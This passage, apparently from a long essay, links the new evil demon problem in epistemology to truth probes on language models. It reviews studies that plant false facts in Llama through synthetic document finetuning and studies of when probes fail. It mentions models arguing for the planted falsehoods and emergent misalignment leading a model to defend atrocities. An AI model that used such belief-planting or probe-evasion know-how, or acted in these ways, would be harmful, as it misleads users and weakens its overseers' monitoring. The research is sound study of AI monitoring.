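Dutant and Olsson mention Juan Comesaña and Michael Bishop, who argue that the generality problem doesn't count against reliabilism in particular, because other theories of justification face it too. Mark Heller answers the problem by arguing that the relevant type of process depends on the context in which someone asks whether a belief is justified. Conee and Feldman reply that ordinary contexts don't single out one type.

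Heller's idea is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. A librarian who asks LLaMA only about very popular people, and can't see its activations, should care about the 52%. An engineer who can run the blocking test, and discards every answer that fails it, should care about the success rate of the remaining answers. This tells them how far to trust the answers, but it works only because each of them has a particular use in mind.

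Researchers would need to choose how to sort answers into types before training a general probe for justification. The labels for a truth probe can come from a reference work, but no reference work lists which of a model's answers are justified. Suppose researchers label an answer as justified if its type is right more than half of the time. If they treat all of LLaMA's answers as one type, none are justified, and the probe has nothing to learn. If they sort the answers by popularity, every answer about a very popular person is justified, including guesses that made little use of the name. If they sort them by the blocking test, those guesses are unjustified, while the 1,406 associated errors are justified as long as their type is still right more than half of the time after researchers sort the correct answers too.

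Probes trained on these different labels might each get a high AUROC when tested against their own labels, so the score wouldn't show whether the researchers had chosen the right type.

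## The new evil demon case and models trained on false documents

Even if reliabilists agreed on how to sort processes into types, the same type could be reliable in one world and unreliable in another, and people in the second world might have no way to know this. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen based an objection to reliabilism on this possibility in 1983, and Cohen developed it in 1984. Philosophers call it the new evil demon problem. The lighthouse model that learned from a forger is a small example of it.

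### The deceived twin

Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* compares two people. Norma walks around a park and forms accurate beliefs about it by looking. Vicki is her psychological duplicate, and everything looks the same to her, but she is floating in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer feeds her senses. Nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, and she can't find this out.

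Descartes used his demon to ask whether anyone knows anything about the world. The new problem sets that worry aside, grants that Norma knows plenty, and asks how Vicki compares with her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives the argument in three steps:

1. Our deceived twins' beliefs are no less justified than ours.
2. The processes that produce our deceived twins' beliefs are wholly unreliable.
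3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

The argument also assumes that our own beliefs are justified. A reliabilist can reject the first premise, or accept it and say that reliability inside the vat is the wrong kind of reliability to measure.

Ralph Wedgwood thinks the case counts against every form of externalism. Norma and Vicki share all their non-factive mental states, which a person can be in whether or not the world is as she takes it to be. Believing that it is sunny is non-factive, while seeing that it is sunny is factive, because nobody can see that it is sunny when it isn't. If Norma and Vicki are equally justified, the simplest explanation is that non-factive states determine whether a person's beliefs are justified, as mentalists say.

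The same point holds when the deception is only partial. *The demon that makes us go mental* (Egeland, 2018) describes Claire, who collects ancient artefacts and vividly remembers her sellers as honest. Many of them are swindlers, and her Viking ring is a replica. Her belief that the ring is Viking seems just as justified as it would be if the sellers were honest. Claire is in much the same position as the lighthouse model, since nothing about her sources showed that they were dishonest.

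A probe must give the same output for twins whose internal states are identical. If the first premise is true, a probe that classifies both twins as justified is correct. If the premise is false, the probe misses a difference between them that more training could not enable it to detect.

### Calling the victim unjustified

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham mentions Thomas Senor, Jack Lyons and Sanford Goldberg, though Goldberg has since changed his mind. These reliabilists think the whole point of justification is to be a good route to truth, and Vicki's beliefs have no chance of being true. They usually grant that she is rational, and suspect that people who call her beliefs justified are confusing rationality with justification.

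Cohen objected that justification is normative, and that nobody should hold a thinker responsible for circumstances she can't know about. If Vicki ought not to believe what she does, we should be able to say where her reasoning goes wrong. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that justification can be normative without depending only on what a thinker could know. Someone who denies that Vicki is justified can say that she merely has an excuse, like the careful driver who ran over a dog.

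Kent Bach and Mylan Engel say that Vicki is justified in believing that she is in a park, but that her belief isn't justified. The first claim is about how well she has conducted herself, and the second is about the belief and where it came from. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel reply that if she is justified in believing it, then her belief is justified too. If Bach and Engel are right, a probe that gives the same result for both twins is right about the thinkers but wrong about their beliefs. Someone who wants an answer from a model needs it to be right about the beliefs.

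Egeland says that most professional philosophers seem to share the intuition behind the first premise, but also cites experiments by John Turri in which non-philosophers' judgements tended to support externalism. Egeland thinks the philosophers' judgements should count for more. This is a bit risky, because philosophers usually learn about the case together with the theories it is supposed to test.

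### Measuring reliability in a better world

Other reliabilists accept that Vicki is justified and measure reliability in worlds other than her own. In 1986 Goldman proposed using "normal worlds", in which our general beliefs about the actual world are true. One of these beliefs is that perception is a good guide to what is around us, so looking is reliable in normal worlds. On this view, Vicki's beliefs are justified even though looking fails her in the vat.

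Goldman dropped the idea two years later. It wasn't clear which general beliefs counted, or whose, and nothing in the theory required them to be sensible. Cohen also gave a counterexample, a possible world where people use clairvoyance waves to detect distant things as accurately as we do with light. Their beliefs seem justified, but clairvoyance isn't reliable in worlds that fit our general beliefs.

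Ernest Sosa's version refers to "our actual world", by which each speaker means the world she is in. We speak truly when we say that Vicki's beliefs are justified, because looking is reliable in our world. But Graham notes that Vicki speaks falsely when she says the same, because looking is unreliable in hers. That seems wrong if she really is justified. On this view, people in an honest world should call both twins justified, and people in a world of forgeries should call neither justified. Each speaker gives the twins the same verdict, so a probe misses no difference in justification between them, but the right labels for its training data depend on which world the labeller is in.

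Goldman next proposed, in 1988, that there are two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified only if the process that produced it is reliable in the believer's environment. It is weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. On this view, Vicki's beliefs are weakly justified and Norma's can be strongly justified. Laurence BonJour objected that this gives Vicki a lesser kind of justification, when the intuition was that she is at least as justified as Norma.

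Goldman could drop the requirement that the process be unreliable, so that both twins would be weakly justified. But then weak justification would just be blamelessness, and a person brainwashed into a belief is blameless too. As Robert Audi stressed, Vicki's beliefs seem to be more than blameless.

### Where a capacity was formed

In 2005 Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer suggested measuring reliability in a thinker's "home world", the set of environments that give her thoughts their content. If surroundings help determine what a thought is about, as in the case of the two islands with identical lighthouse records, someone who had spent her whole life in a vat wouldn't be Norma's mental duplicate. She couldn't share Norma's beliefs about trees, because she would never have interacted with a tree.

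In *The Evil Demon Inside*, Silins considers the view that a person can experience a colour only if her experiences of that colour reliably track it. On this view, two people with the same experiences would also be equally reliable, so mentalism would be compatible with reliabilism, and the usual definitions would not cleanly separate the two sides. Silins therefore prefers to define the sides by their views on demon cases.

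Juan Comesaña replied to the appeal to content with the case of a woman who lives normally until the day after her thirtieth birthday, when a demon starts deceiving her. She still has ordinary thoughts about trees, but most of her new beliefs are false. Majors and Sawyer can say that she is still justified, because her way of forming beliefs was reliable in the environment where she acquired her concepts. Oddly, though, she would be right to think that her new beliefs were justified but wrong to infer that a reliable process was producing them.

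Tyler Burge similarly answers that a perceptual system must be reliable in the conditions that gave it its ability to represent things. Graham thinks Burge gets the cases right but doesn't explain why reliability in those conditions should justify beliefs formed in other conditions, since Scottish banknotes won't buy coffee in New Jersey just because they would in Glasgow.

Graham fills the gap with an account of functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they exist partly as a result of past hearts pumping blood. If a surgeon removed a heart and kept it beating in a dish, it would pump no blood, but it would still work normally, meaning the way hearts worked when they acquired that function. If perception has the function of reliably producing true beliefs, Vicki's perception is likewise working as it should. Graham counts this as a real grade of justification because past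 success in getting things right defines what it is for perception to work properly. Vicki lacks a higher grade, which also requires normal conditions.

This is probably the best reliabilist reply, because it explains why people have conflicting intuitions about the case. But it doesn't give internalists all they want. Michael Bergmann, who holds a similar view, concedes that only some deceived duplicates are justified. On his view, a creature's beliefs aren't justified if its faculties weren't reliable even in the environment they were designed for, however much its mental life resembles ours. Graham likewise accepts that if our own world had always been a demon world, our perceptual experiences wouldn't justify any beliefs.

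Graham thinks functions can come from trial-and-error learning as well as evolution, when something persists because of an effect it had earlier. Training a language model looks like a case of this, since it keeps whatever helps to predict the text. Whether the model acquires the function of forming true beliefs depends on whether true beliefs helped it predict. In a library with one forged archive, the model's general ability to learn from documents could have acquired that function from all the genuine ones, so even its belief in the forged date would have the lower grade of justification. In a library where every document was false, true beliefs would never have helped. Two models with the same weights could therefore differ in whether they have this function.

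### Excuses and knowledge

Timothy Williamson takes knowledge as the starting point of epistemology instead of defining it in terms of belief, truth and justification. On this "knowledge-first" approach, a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. This is even stricter than reliabilism, because any false belief is unjustified, even if the believer has excellent eyesight. On this view, Vicki's beliefs about the park are all unjustified, but she has what Williamson calls a "cast-iron excuse" for them.

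One objection starts from Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. If people should match their confidence to their evidence, Norma should be more confident than Vicki that she has hands, even though neither could tell which of them she was.

Another objection comes from James Pryor, and Egeland uses it to defend internalism. Pryor compares three victims of deception. A careless victim ignores his experiences and believes whatever he likes. A brainwashed victim tries to follow his experiences but fails because someone has damaged his reasoning. A careful victim believes exactly what his experiences support. Neither the brainwashed victim nor the careful one is to blame, but the careful one seems to get something right that the brainwashed one doesn't. Calling both blameless but unjustified leaves out this difference.

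Williamson answered in 2016 that a victim can be disposed to follow the norms of justification even when he can't follow them, and that this disposition gives him an excuse that other victims lack. The dispute is now at least partly about whether to call such a victim justified or merely excused. Whichever word is used, the three victims differ internally, so a probe could in principle distinguish the careful victim from the other two, but not from someone who sees the real world and reasons in the same way.

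*The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) defends a position in between. Publicly known facts count as evidence, and a deceived thinker lacks them. But evidence isn't limited to what people know, so she can often still have enough to be justified. On this view, a probe could correctly classify both twins as justified but miss a difference in the evidence that justified them.

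### A demon for internalists

In *Three Forms of Internalism and the New Evil Demon Problem* (2012), Andrew Moon argued that the same kind of case is a problem for nearly all internalists. Most of them think that a person's justification depends partly on beliefs she isn't conscious of at the moment, or on states she was in earlier. Moon imagined a twin of Augustine who shares all the conscious states of his seventy-six years but has no unconscious mental states. Life feels the same to both. If that is a good reason to say that Vicki is as justified as Norma, it seems an equally good reason to say that the twin's conscious beliefs are as justified as Augustine's, in which case stored beliefs would make no difference.

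Kevin McCain replied that such a twin is impossible, because a conscious belief requires concepts and dispositions, which involve unconscious states. In *The New Evil Demon, a Frankfurt-style Counterfactual Intervener, and a Subject's Perspective*, Moon answers by imagining a demon who deletes only the unconscious states that the conscious ones don't require.

Moon also gives a smaller case, in which Melissa looks at the horizon and believes she is watching a beautiful sunset, partly because of a background belief that it is evening. For three seconds, a demon removes the background belief but keeps the conscious one in place, and Melissa notices nothing. Moon thinks she is justified throughout, while McCain thinks she has lost an essential part of her evidence and should suspend judgement until it comes back.

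Strong internalists, who think that only conscious states matter for justification, can handle Melissa's case but have trouble with Sally's. Sally has just woken up with no idea how long she has slept. She sees the same sky as Melissa and also takes it for a sunset, though for all she knows it could be sunrise. Strong internalists have to say that she is as justified as Melissa. Moon finds none of the internalist answers satisfactory and calls the result a true puzzle.

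Language models have rough counterparts of these states. A model's current activations are a bit like what a person has in mind at the moment, though they need not be conscious. Its weights are like stored beliefs, and its training history is like a person's past. Suppose two models compute the same activations while reading the harbour records, but only one model's weights store the fact that a clerk rewrote those records from memory after a fire. If the prompt doesn't make the model retrieve that fact, a probe of its activations can't detect it. An internalist who counts stored beliefs would say that the probe missed a reason for doubt inside the model, while the counterpart of a strong internalist, who counts only current activations, would say that it missed nothing.

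The table covers a probe that classifies an honest model's beliefs as justified, and so must classify a deceived model's beliefs the same way when both models are in the same internal state. In the middle column, the deceived model was trained on honest text but is now given only forgeries, like the woman whose demon arrived when she was thirty. In the last column, it was also trained only on forgeries.

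| View | Deceived only after training | Deceived from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mentalism | The probe is right | Right, if the models' mental states match |
| Outright denial | It misses a difference | It misses a difference |
| Normal worlds | Right | Right |
| Strong and weak justification | Right about weak (if that just means blameless), wrong about strong | The same |
| Home worlds | Right | It misses a difference, in content or in justification |
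| Proper function | Right about the lower grade | It misses a difference |
| Knowledge first | It misses a difference | It misses a difference |

Where the probe is right, it is because the view of justification in question doesn't require the model's beliefs to be likely to be true in its present surroundings. Anyone relying on the model's answers would still need another way to find out whether they are likely to be true.

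### Planting false facts in Llama

Researchers can't put a model in a demon world, but they can train it on documents that are false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, to find out whether it would really believe them. They compared three methods:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions that presented the claim as true, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
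- Direct editing: they changed the weights that link a subject to a fact about it, for example so that the best temperature for baking a cake became 450°F instead of 350°F.
- Synthetic document finetuning: a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that all treated the claim as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

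Direct editing mostly failed. The other two methods produced models that applied the false claim even in tasks that didn't ask about it directly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

Those two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was absurd, and some tried to persuade Claude of it. Longer reasoning hardly helped. Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, changed its position partway through its reasoning no more than 10% of the time.

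The researchers then trained an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the planted claims. They counted the planting as successful only when the probe classified the planted answer as true and the correct answer as false. Both prompting and document training had high success rates on all but the most absurd claims. So the probe gave similar results for claims the model would abandon under pressure and claims it would defend.

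In a stricter test, the researchers put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had planted nothing. This time they trained the probe to separate truths from falsehoods on 59 of the 60 topics, including the planted ones, and tested it on the remaining topic, repeating this for every topic. If any single direction in the activations separated planted falsehoods from truths in general, this method had a good chance of finding it. The probes caught most of the falsehoods. The table shows the results for falsehoods planted by document training.

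| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | The probes missed all of them |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | They missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Caught |
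| Absurdity | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Caught |

### How close this comes to the demon

The thought experiment compares two thinkers who are in the same state in different worlds, whereas the stricter test compares different claims inside one model. A sentence about Roman concrete and a sentence about Indonesia produce different activations whether or not they are true, so a probe could in principle separate them. The probes missed the invented events because the linear directions they had learned did not work on new topics, not because identical states limited their accuracy.

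An exact match for the new evil demon case would need a second world in which Indonesia really did withdraw its application and someone trained Llama on the same documents in the same order. The two models would then have identical weights, and no probe could tell them apart. The false claims about events after the end of Llama's original training data come closest to this, since Llama had learned nothing that contradicted them. These claims were also easy to believe, because Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events and planted the claim that they hadn't happened. Llama often leaned towards the false version before it was trained on the false documents.

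A more important mismatch is that Vicki responds to her experiences exactly as she should, whereas it isn't clear that Llama responded well to its documents. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous experts and institutions, invented ones, or none, and this made almost no difference to how firmly the models adopted the claims. They also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and a longer version listed the false parts. These notices reduced the models' acceptance of the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Yet when asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the contents as false.

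A model that would have come to believe a claim even when its sources said they were lying looks more like Pryor's brainwashed victim than his careful one. It is hard to say that such a model believes the claim because the sources support it. An internalist could therefore accept everything Cohen said about the deceived twin and still deny that Llama's planted beliefs were justified.

Some internalists might count a planted belief as justified. Feldman and Conee count a belief about broccoli as justified once the believer has forgotten its unreliable source, and they might treat a planted belief the same way. A trained Llama can cite many supporting details in a debate and may retain no trace of the notices. Under Goldman's original theory, the planted belief would be much harder to justify.

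One kind of training did block the false beliefs. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which they told it that the claim was false and instructed it to pretend otherwise. Without those instructions, the model no longer treated the claim as true. They suggest that the training changed how the model played a role without changing its ordinary beliefs.

Holding on to a claim under pressure isn't a sign that the claim is justified either. A model has reason to doubt a claim when it is told that it has just been trained on a falsehood, or when it is given a good argument against the claim. A prompted model that gives up the claim may be responding to evidence better than a document-trained model that defends it. These tests were meant to measure how deeply a model believes something, which doesn't show whether the belief is reasonable.

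### Why a trace need not mean disbelief

The stricter probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. For prompted claims, it is fairly plausible that Llama believed they were false all along, because the models also dropped them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues warn against drawing the same conclusion about document-trained claims, because the probe may have picked up a leftover from training that has nothing to do with what the model believes. Similarly, a brain scan might show which facts someone had learned from a particularly strange lecture, even if she believed all of them.

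The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages did. The researchers broke one of the probes down into more interpretable features and found that it relied partly on how normal a text seemed and partly on whether it described a hypothetical scenario. The second feature is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the documents, because a model that stores a claim as a supposition may not fully believe it.

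The 20 planted truths were included to control for this problem. They also came from synthetic documents, so a probe that merely detected such documents would have misclassified them. When the researchers left the planted truths out, the probes caught more of the false events dated before the end of the training data, but still none dated after it. This suggests that signs of synthetic training help a probe when this control is absent. The control may not remove all such signs, since documents about false claims could be odder than documents about true ones.

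Behaviour can help show what a trace means. The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A trace in this model is consistent with partial belief at best. If a model defends a claim in every setting, a similar trace is much weaker evidence of disbelief. A more direct test would be to remove the trace from the activations and see whether the model became more willing to rely on the claim. If nothing changed, the model probably wasn't using the trace as a sign of falsehood.

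A trace could also affect justification. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about synthetic document finetuning might use such traces to work out which of its beliefs someone had planted. Unlike its honestly trained counterpart, it would then have a reason to doubt those beliefs, so even an internalist would say the two differed in justification. The models in the study gave no sign of doing this. The researchers trained some of them on descriptions of the technique and put a description in the prompt for others, but both groups believed the planted facts as much as before.

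## What truth probes have been found to track

The truth probe that Slocum and colleagues applied to Llama classified many planted falsehoods as true, so it wasn't detecting truth alone. It may have been detecting Llama's beliefs, its confidence, the likelihood of the wording, or some sign that the statement was justified. Ordinary training statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" have all these properties, so researchers have to test probes on statements that have some of them but not others.

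### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on the activations of OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook. They used 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested each probe on a topic it hadn't been trained on. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, their probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements on a new topic correctly. (The highest figure was for capitals, which overlapped a lot with the cities in the training data.)

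Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It gives a probe pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains it to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the plain statement and p⁻ is its output for the negated one. The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but get a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 get only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. A probe can also get a low penalty just by detecting which statement contains "not". Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests still did it.

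Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a simpler method, subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting direction separated true statements from false ones across topics and sentence structures, and shifting activations along it made models treat false statements as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on plain statements about other topics classified only 37% to 41% of the negated scientific facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. Adding the plain versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature other than truth that correlates with truth in the training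 data.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests what such a feature might be. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards (AUROC near 0). They had probably learned whether the city and the country match, which would lead them to classify "Paris is not in France" as true. From the middle layers on, probes trained on the plain statements also worked well on negated ones.

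Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to weak models rather than to the probing method. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. They also probed each model at only one layer, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that at this layer the direction that reverses for negated sentences still accounts for about as much of the truth-related variation as the direction that doesn't. Probing a few layers later might therefore have eliminated some of the failures.

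As a control, Bao and colleagues also trained the same kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 in the trained model, so the original probes were detecting something the model had learned in training. The control doesn't show whether that was truth, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that it is likely to be a mixture of fact and widely accepted opinion.

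### Recalled facts and worked-out answers

Poulis and colleagues also compared facts a model can recall with answers it has to work out. Probes trained on simple statements about cities transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on new lists of five.

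Arithmetic gave a similar pattern. Probes trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" did well on new one-step sums, much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step sums. Probes trained on two-step sums still scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

This is a plain failure if the probe is supposed to detect truth, but less clearly one if it is supposed to detect belief. A model given a three-step sum without room to write out its working may not have formed any belief about the answer for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine what the models would have answered. But the 0.82 for lists of five cities is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the model's states did carry information about whether those statements were true, in a form that the probe trained on shorter lists couldn't detect.

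These results fit Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that internal states mainly reflect recall. They also count against treating the truth direction as a general sign of justification, because an answer the model works out carefully can be as well justified as one it recalls.

### Directions that change with the prompt

The direction a probe finds also depends on the text around the statement. Poulis and colleagues presented the same statements alone and after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, probes trained on the two versions pointed in almost unrelated directions in the early and middle layers. The similarity of two directions is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

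A low cosine doesn't prove that two probes detect different properties, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, quite different directions can sort the same statements equally well. Transfer is a better test. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to the version with the question, the probes lost accuracy, sharply at some layers.

Asking the model to judge the statements sometimes helped, though. When both training and test statements came with an instruction to judge them, probes trained on two-step sums transferred to simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96, but without the instruction they transferred poorly. The instruction may make the model prepare a "yes" or "no", and the probe may be detecting that upcoming answer, whatever the topic.

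Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how wording affects a different kind of probe, meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. For each of ten models, Noël wrapped the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording and computed a direction from each combination. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings averaged about 0.37, an angle of roughly 68 degrees. Across four models of increasing size, scores seemed to rise or fall with size depending on the wording. Researchers build many truth directions by the same method, so a comparison like Bao and colleagues', which found better truth directions in more capable models, should use several wordings.

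*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the output of a fixed probe on Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer the model kept over a dialogue. The evidence is only correlational, but this is how a probe should behave if it tracks the model's belief rather than the truth.

### Statements the model cannot judge

A probe with one output, p for true and 1 − p for false, cannot show that a model has no basis for a judgement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with invented names that no model could have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". The study covered 16 models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

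Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the two-way probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. They counted a statement as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". The probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. Results were better with a design that trains separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, uses every token instead of only the last, and combines the three outputs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models carry a third signal, distinct from both truth and falsehood.

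This may be the closest that existing probes come to detecting grounds, since a model that has read nothing about Staakess has no grounds for placing it anywhere. But the signal could just as well mark unfamiliar names, as a feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma does. Feldman and Conee's example, "The number of ducks in the world is even", would help to decide between these explanations, because it contains only familiar words but nobody has evidence for or against it. If the third probe flagged this sentence too, it would be detecting more than unfamiliar names, but the datasets contain no such statements.

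In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same invented statements and added familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They retrained the three-signal kind of probe with the invented statements labelled as true, and measured what share of the actually true statements it stopped classifying as true. The share was 2.1% for cities, 4.5% for medicines and 32.7% for word meanings. When they labelled the fiction as true instead, it was only 0.4%, 0.6% and 4.1%.

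Dies and colleagues describe these losses as beliefs that the models retracted, but that seems wrong for the probing results, because only the labels and the probe changed, not the models. The figures show that sentences with invented words lie close to true sentences in the models' activations, especially when the true sentences also contain rare words. For example, the true sentence "Hoagy is a synonym of an Italian sandwich" doesn't look much more familiar than the meaningless "Dostab is a scencer". Fiction lies further from true sentences, even though models have read a lot about it, so a truth probe isn't simply detecting that a model has met a claim before.

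### Playing a character

When a model plays Charles Darwin, it will say that a luminiferous ether carries light. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the truth direction tracks the character's beliefs. They used ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote 240 false statements, 120 that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. This varies what the character believes while every statement stays false.

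The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and rescaled the output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had each model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Rise in the probe's output for the false claims | Claims defended when challenged |
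|---|---|---|
| 300 questions answered in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, a longer process that starts from a written account of the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. For this row, the researchers used other false claims. The 0.28 rise is for claims that deny or defend historical atrocities.

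The model trained on 300 answers played its role convincingly, giving the character's name, era and occupation almost every time. But when challenged, it mostly gave up the character's false beliefs, while defending 65% of claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time. The probe and challenge results therefore both indicate that it was acting. The results also agree to some extent on individual claims. The model defended about 27% of claims with a probe output one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those one standard deviation below.

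Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to tell what people in the character's era believed from what they rejected. The cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, almost exactly a right angle, so the truth probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say. But two random directions in a space this large would also be nearly at right angles. The result therefore rules out a close match between the two signals, but it doesn't show that the model specifically separates them.

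After the lighter training, the character's false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true, but only 0.05 of that came from the training. The rest was there before the model was asked to play a part. Many of these claims are plausible or common in old books, and the probe may have been responding to that. Some were also once reasonable to believe. Physicists in Darwin's day had decent evidence for the ether, so they could be justified in believing the statement about it even though it is false. The model doesn't share their justification, because it was also trained on what came later.

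### Truth or the model's own verdict

A model's opinion of an answer usually agrees with the facts, so a probe trained to detect correct answers may have learned to detect the opinion. Suppose a probe adds 1 to an answer's score if the answer is correct and subtracts 1 if it is wrong, then adds 2 if the model thinks it is correct and subtracts 2 if the model thinks it is wrong. Correct answers that the model accepts score 3, and wrong answers that it rejects score −3. If nearly all answers are of these two kinds, the probe will seem to detect correctness very well. But when the model is mistaken, the score follows its opinion, so the probe gives 1 to a wrong answer that the model accepts and −1 to a correct answer that it rejects.

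Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected answers of all four kinds. Four models answered questions about mathematics and film actors, with eight attempts at each question. For each model, Lu kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The model then judged whether each answer was correct, and Lu kept only the confident judgements. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the model saw the request to judge it.

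Lu first computed a direction from correct and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. Lu tested directions from mathematics on films, and directions from films on mathematics. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model accepted above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87. Lu then used all four kinds of answer (correct or wrong, accepted or rejected) to separate a direction for correctness from a direction for the model's judgement. On answers the model misjudged, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44 for correctness, worse than chance every time. Because the model's judgement is always the opposite of the truth on these answers, a score of 0.17 for correctness is a score of 0.83 for the judgement, so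 even the direction meant to isolate correctness tracked the model's judgement.

The pattern remained after Lu adjusted for the length of each answer and the probability the model assigned to its wording, so likelihood alone doesn't explain it. The test is hard for a truth probe, though, because it uses only cases in which the model is confidently wrong about its own answer, where its states are least likely to contain the truth in a readable form. Lu says the sample can't show how common such cases are. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and a nonlinear probe might do better.

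This is fairly good news for someone who wants to know what a model believes, since the signal that carries over to new subjects seems to be the model's own assessment. But Lu points out that the assessment may rest on familiarity or fluency as well as on evidence. A probe that detects it would give a high output even for a belief held on poor grounds.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem with probes trained only on cases where a model follows its instructions. Such a probe can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, even when a linear probe could recover the truth from the same activations. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two labels agree in all of them.

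### Confidence and calibration

A detector is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is different from ranking. Halving every output of a calibrated probe doesn't change the order of the claims or the AUROC, but claims that are true 80% of the time now get 0.4.

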